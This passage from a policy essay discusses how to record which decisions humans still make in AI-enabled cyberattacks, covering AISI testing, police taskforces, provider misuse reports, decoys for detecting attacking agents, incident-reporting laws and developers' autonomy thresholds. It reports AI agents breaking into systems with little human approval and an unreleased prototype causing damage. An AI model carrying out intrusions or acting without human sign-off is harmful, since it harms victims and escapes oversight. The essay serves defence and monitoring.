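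Organizations would have to agree on what the tags mean, or their diagrams would be no easier to compare than the claims to be first. They should be careful with two of the tool's automated features. One uses AI to draft a diagram from a written report, and if the report describes an attack as "autonomous", the draft may repeat the word without evidence. The other suggests techniques that often occur together, based on threat reports and detection data. That helps fill gaps in a familiar kind of attack, but analysts looking for changes shouldn't fill gaps with what earlier attackers usually did. Cunningham and Robbins expect analysts to check the results against the source material.

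### Who could keep the record

AISI already does some of the necessary work. Its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes a team that identifies the critical stages at which AI could make crimes more successful, then tests whether models have reached an "inflection point". The team works with British government experts on serious crime and analyzes anonymized records of how people use AI. It also studies crimes other than hacking, so it might notice agents taking over the fraud and money handling that network defenders seldom see.

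The criminal misuse tests in AISI's research agenda are less suited to this purpose. Researchers sent models requests for help with crimes, and another model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Each test was a single text request, so it measured whether a model would advise a criminal, the lowest of the four degrees of AI involvement. AISI also planned to test agents, and its criminal misuse team was recruiting people to build those tests.

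Police could supply evidence on the stages that are missing from most published cases. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* summarizes a proposal from the university and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. The proposal calls for an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's fight against serious and organized crime. The taskforce would collect data from police forces across the UK and log criminal groups' use of AI. Investigators who seize a suspect's computer may find the agent's instructions, and those who trace the money may learn who laundered it. This evidence would be excellent but late, since it usually comes after an arrest. The proposal would also use police intelligence to inform AI testing. If a criminal case showed that humans no longer made a particular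 decision, testers could check whether the next model can make it.

AI providers can see more of an attack than anyone else while it is happening. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse identifies dozens of operations by number, as the company had done with GTG-1002. If Anthropic kept the same number for a group over several years, it could check whether that group supervised a newer model less. This would be better evidence than comparing different groups, which may always have worked differently. But if a group used Claude for one stage and an open-weight model for the next, Anthropic would have a record of only the first.

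*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues) proposes two measures that would help track human decisions. One is a standard format for model providers to report threats from agents. The other is an exchange through which model providers and cloud companies would detect such agents at their source and coordinate a response. The standard format could include a field for the last known human approval, although neither proposal is primarily meant to record human decisions. Without that field, companies using the exchange could easily collect thousands of technical traces and still not know who was in charge.

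The same report recommends decoy systems that attract attacking agents and reveal how they behave. Decoys can record agents running on any model, including models that no provider monitors. But they record only what reaches them, so a person's approval would appear only as a pause in the agent's activity, if at all. They also miss attackers who recognize them or who choose victims too carefully to encounter one.

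Reporting laws could bring in cases that companies would rather not publish. The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires organizations in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, more details within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. These reports cover details such as severity, impact and likely cause. Victims would rarely know whether the attacker's agent had waited for human approval, so most would answer "unknown" if that question were added. California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, requires reports from AI developers, who are more likely to know. But it covers only a narrow set of critical safety incidents, which would leave out most criminal misuse.

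None of these bodies alone could follow an attack from the choice of a victim to the spending of the money. The most practical arrangement is probably for providers and police to classify their own cases in a common format and for a public body such as AISI to combine them.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Leading AI developers have published safety frameworks that set out what they will do when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for these developers, says that every member has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

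OpenAI's framework has two levels, and the higher one depends on autonomy. A model reaches the "High" level if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

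The first route to "Critical" is close to a threshold for particular stages, since it covers weaponization and exploitation. The second covers the whole technical attack, but a person still supplies the goal. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's highest level while people still chose the purpose of every attack.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" model also requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for requiring safeguards during development, because a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

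In August, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for its unreleased Astra model. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". This early warning carried consequences and came more than three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results.

But these thresholds would miss much of what the record is meant to detect. They concern protected targets, while JadePuffer's agent entered through a known flaw that nobody had fixed. They also describe what a model can do, not which decisions its users let it make. A criminal could start letting an agent break into poorly defended companies without approval, even if no model had reached a new threshold.

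Autonomy also tends to have its own category. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists advanced autonomous behavior separately from cyber threats and says that methods for assessing it are still evolving. When OpenAI revised its framework, it made long-range autonomy a research area, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. If different teams handle the two subjects, neither team might worry about an agent that is mediocre at hacking but needs almost no supervision.

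### Whether to publish the record

A detailed account of which decisions people still make could help attackers decide what to automate next. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* warns that publications on AI and cyber threats can create "significant security risks and information hazards", and the Forum has experts review all such material before publication. AISI also says it can't publish its methods in full because they are sensitive.

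The usual reply is that a warning needs to describe only the broad stages of an attack. "A person chose the victim, and an agent broke in after approval" contains no method that an attacker could copy. Attackers know their own operations better than any outside analyst, and news reports already contain most of this information. Anthropic's published interactive map of the techniques in its account study is far more detailed than a table of stages.

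I find this reply convincing for a table of who decided what, but less so for explanations of why a person was needed. A record of exactly which agent errors an operator had to correct could help the next attacker fix them in advance. Defenders and testers may need that detail, but the public can see a trend without it.

Coarse records are also harder to check. To determine how much control GTG-1002's operators had over the use of stolen passwords, for example, outsiders would need details that Anthropic may have good reason to withhold.

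A two-level record would avoid some of these problems. The public version would give the stage, who decided, the kind of evidence and the degree of confidence, and investigators would share the details privately. Cunningham and Robbins note that Attack Flow already supports labels that tell recipients how widely they may share information. Outsiders would still have to trust the people who classified the cases. Two organizations could reduce that problem by classifying the same cases separately and publishing how often they disagreed.
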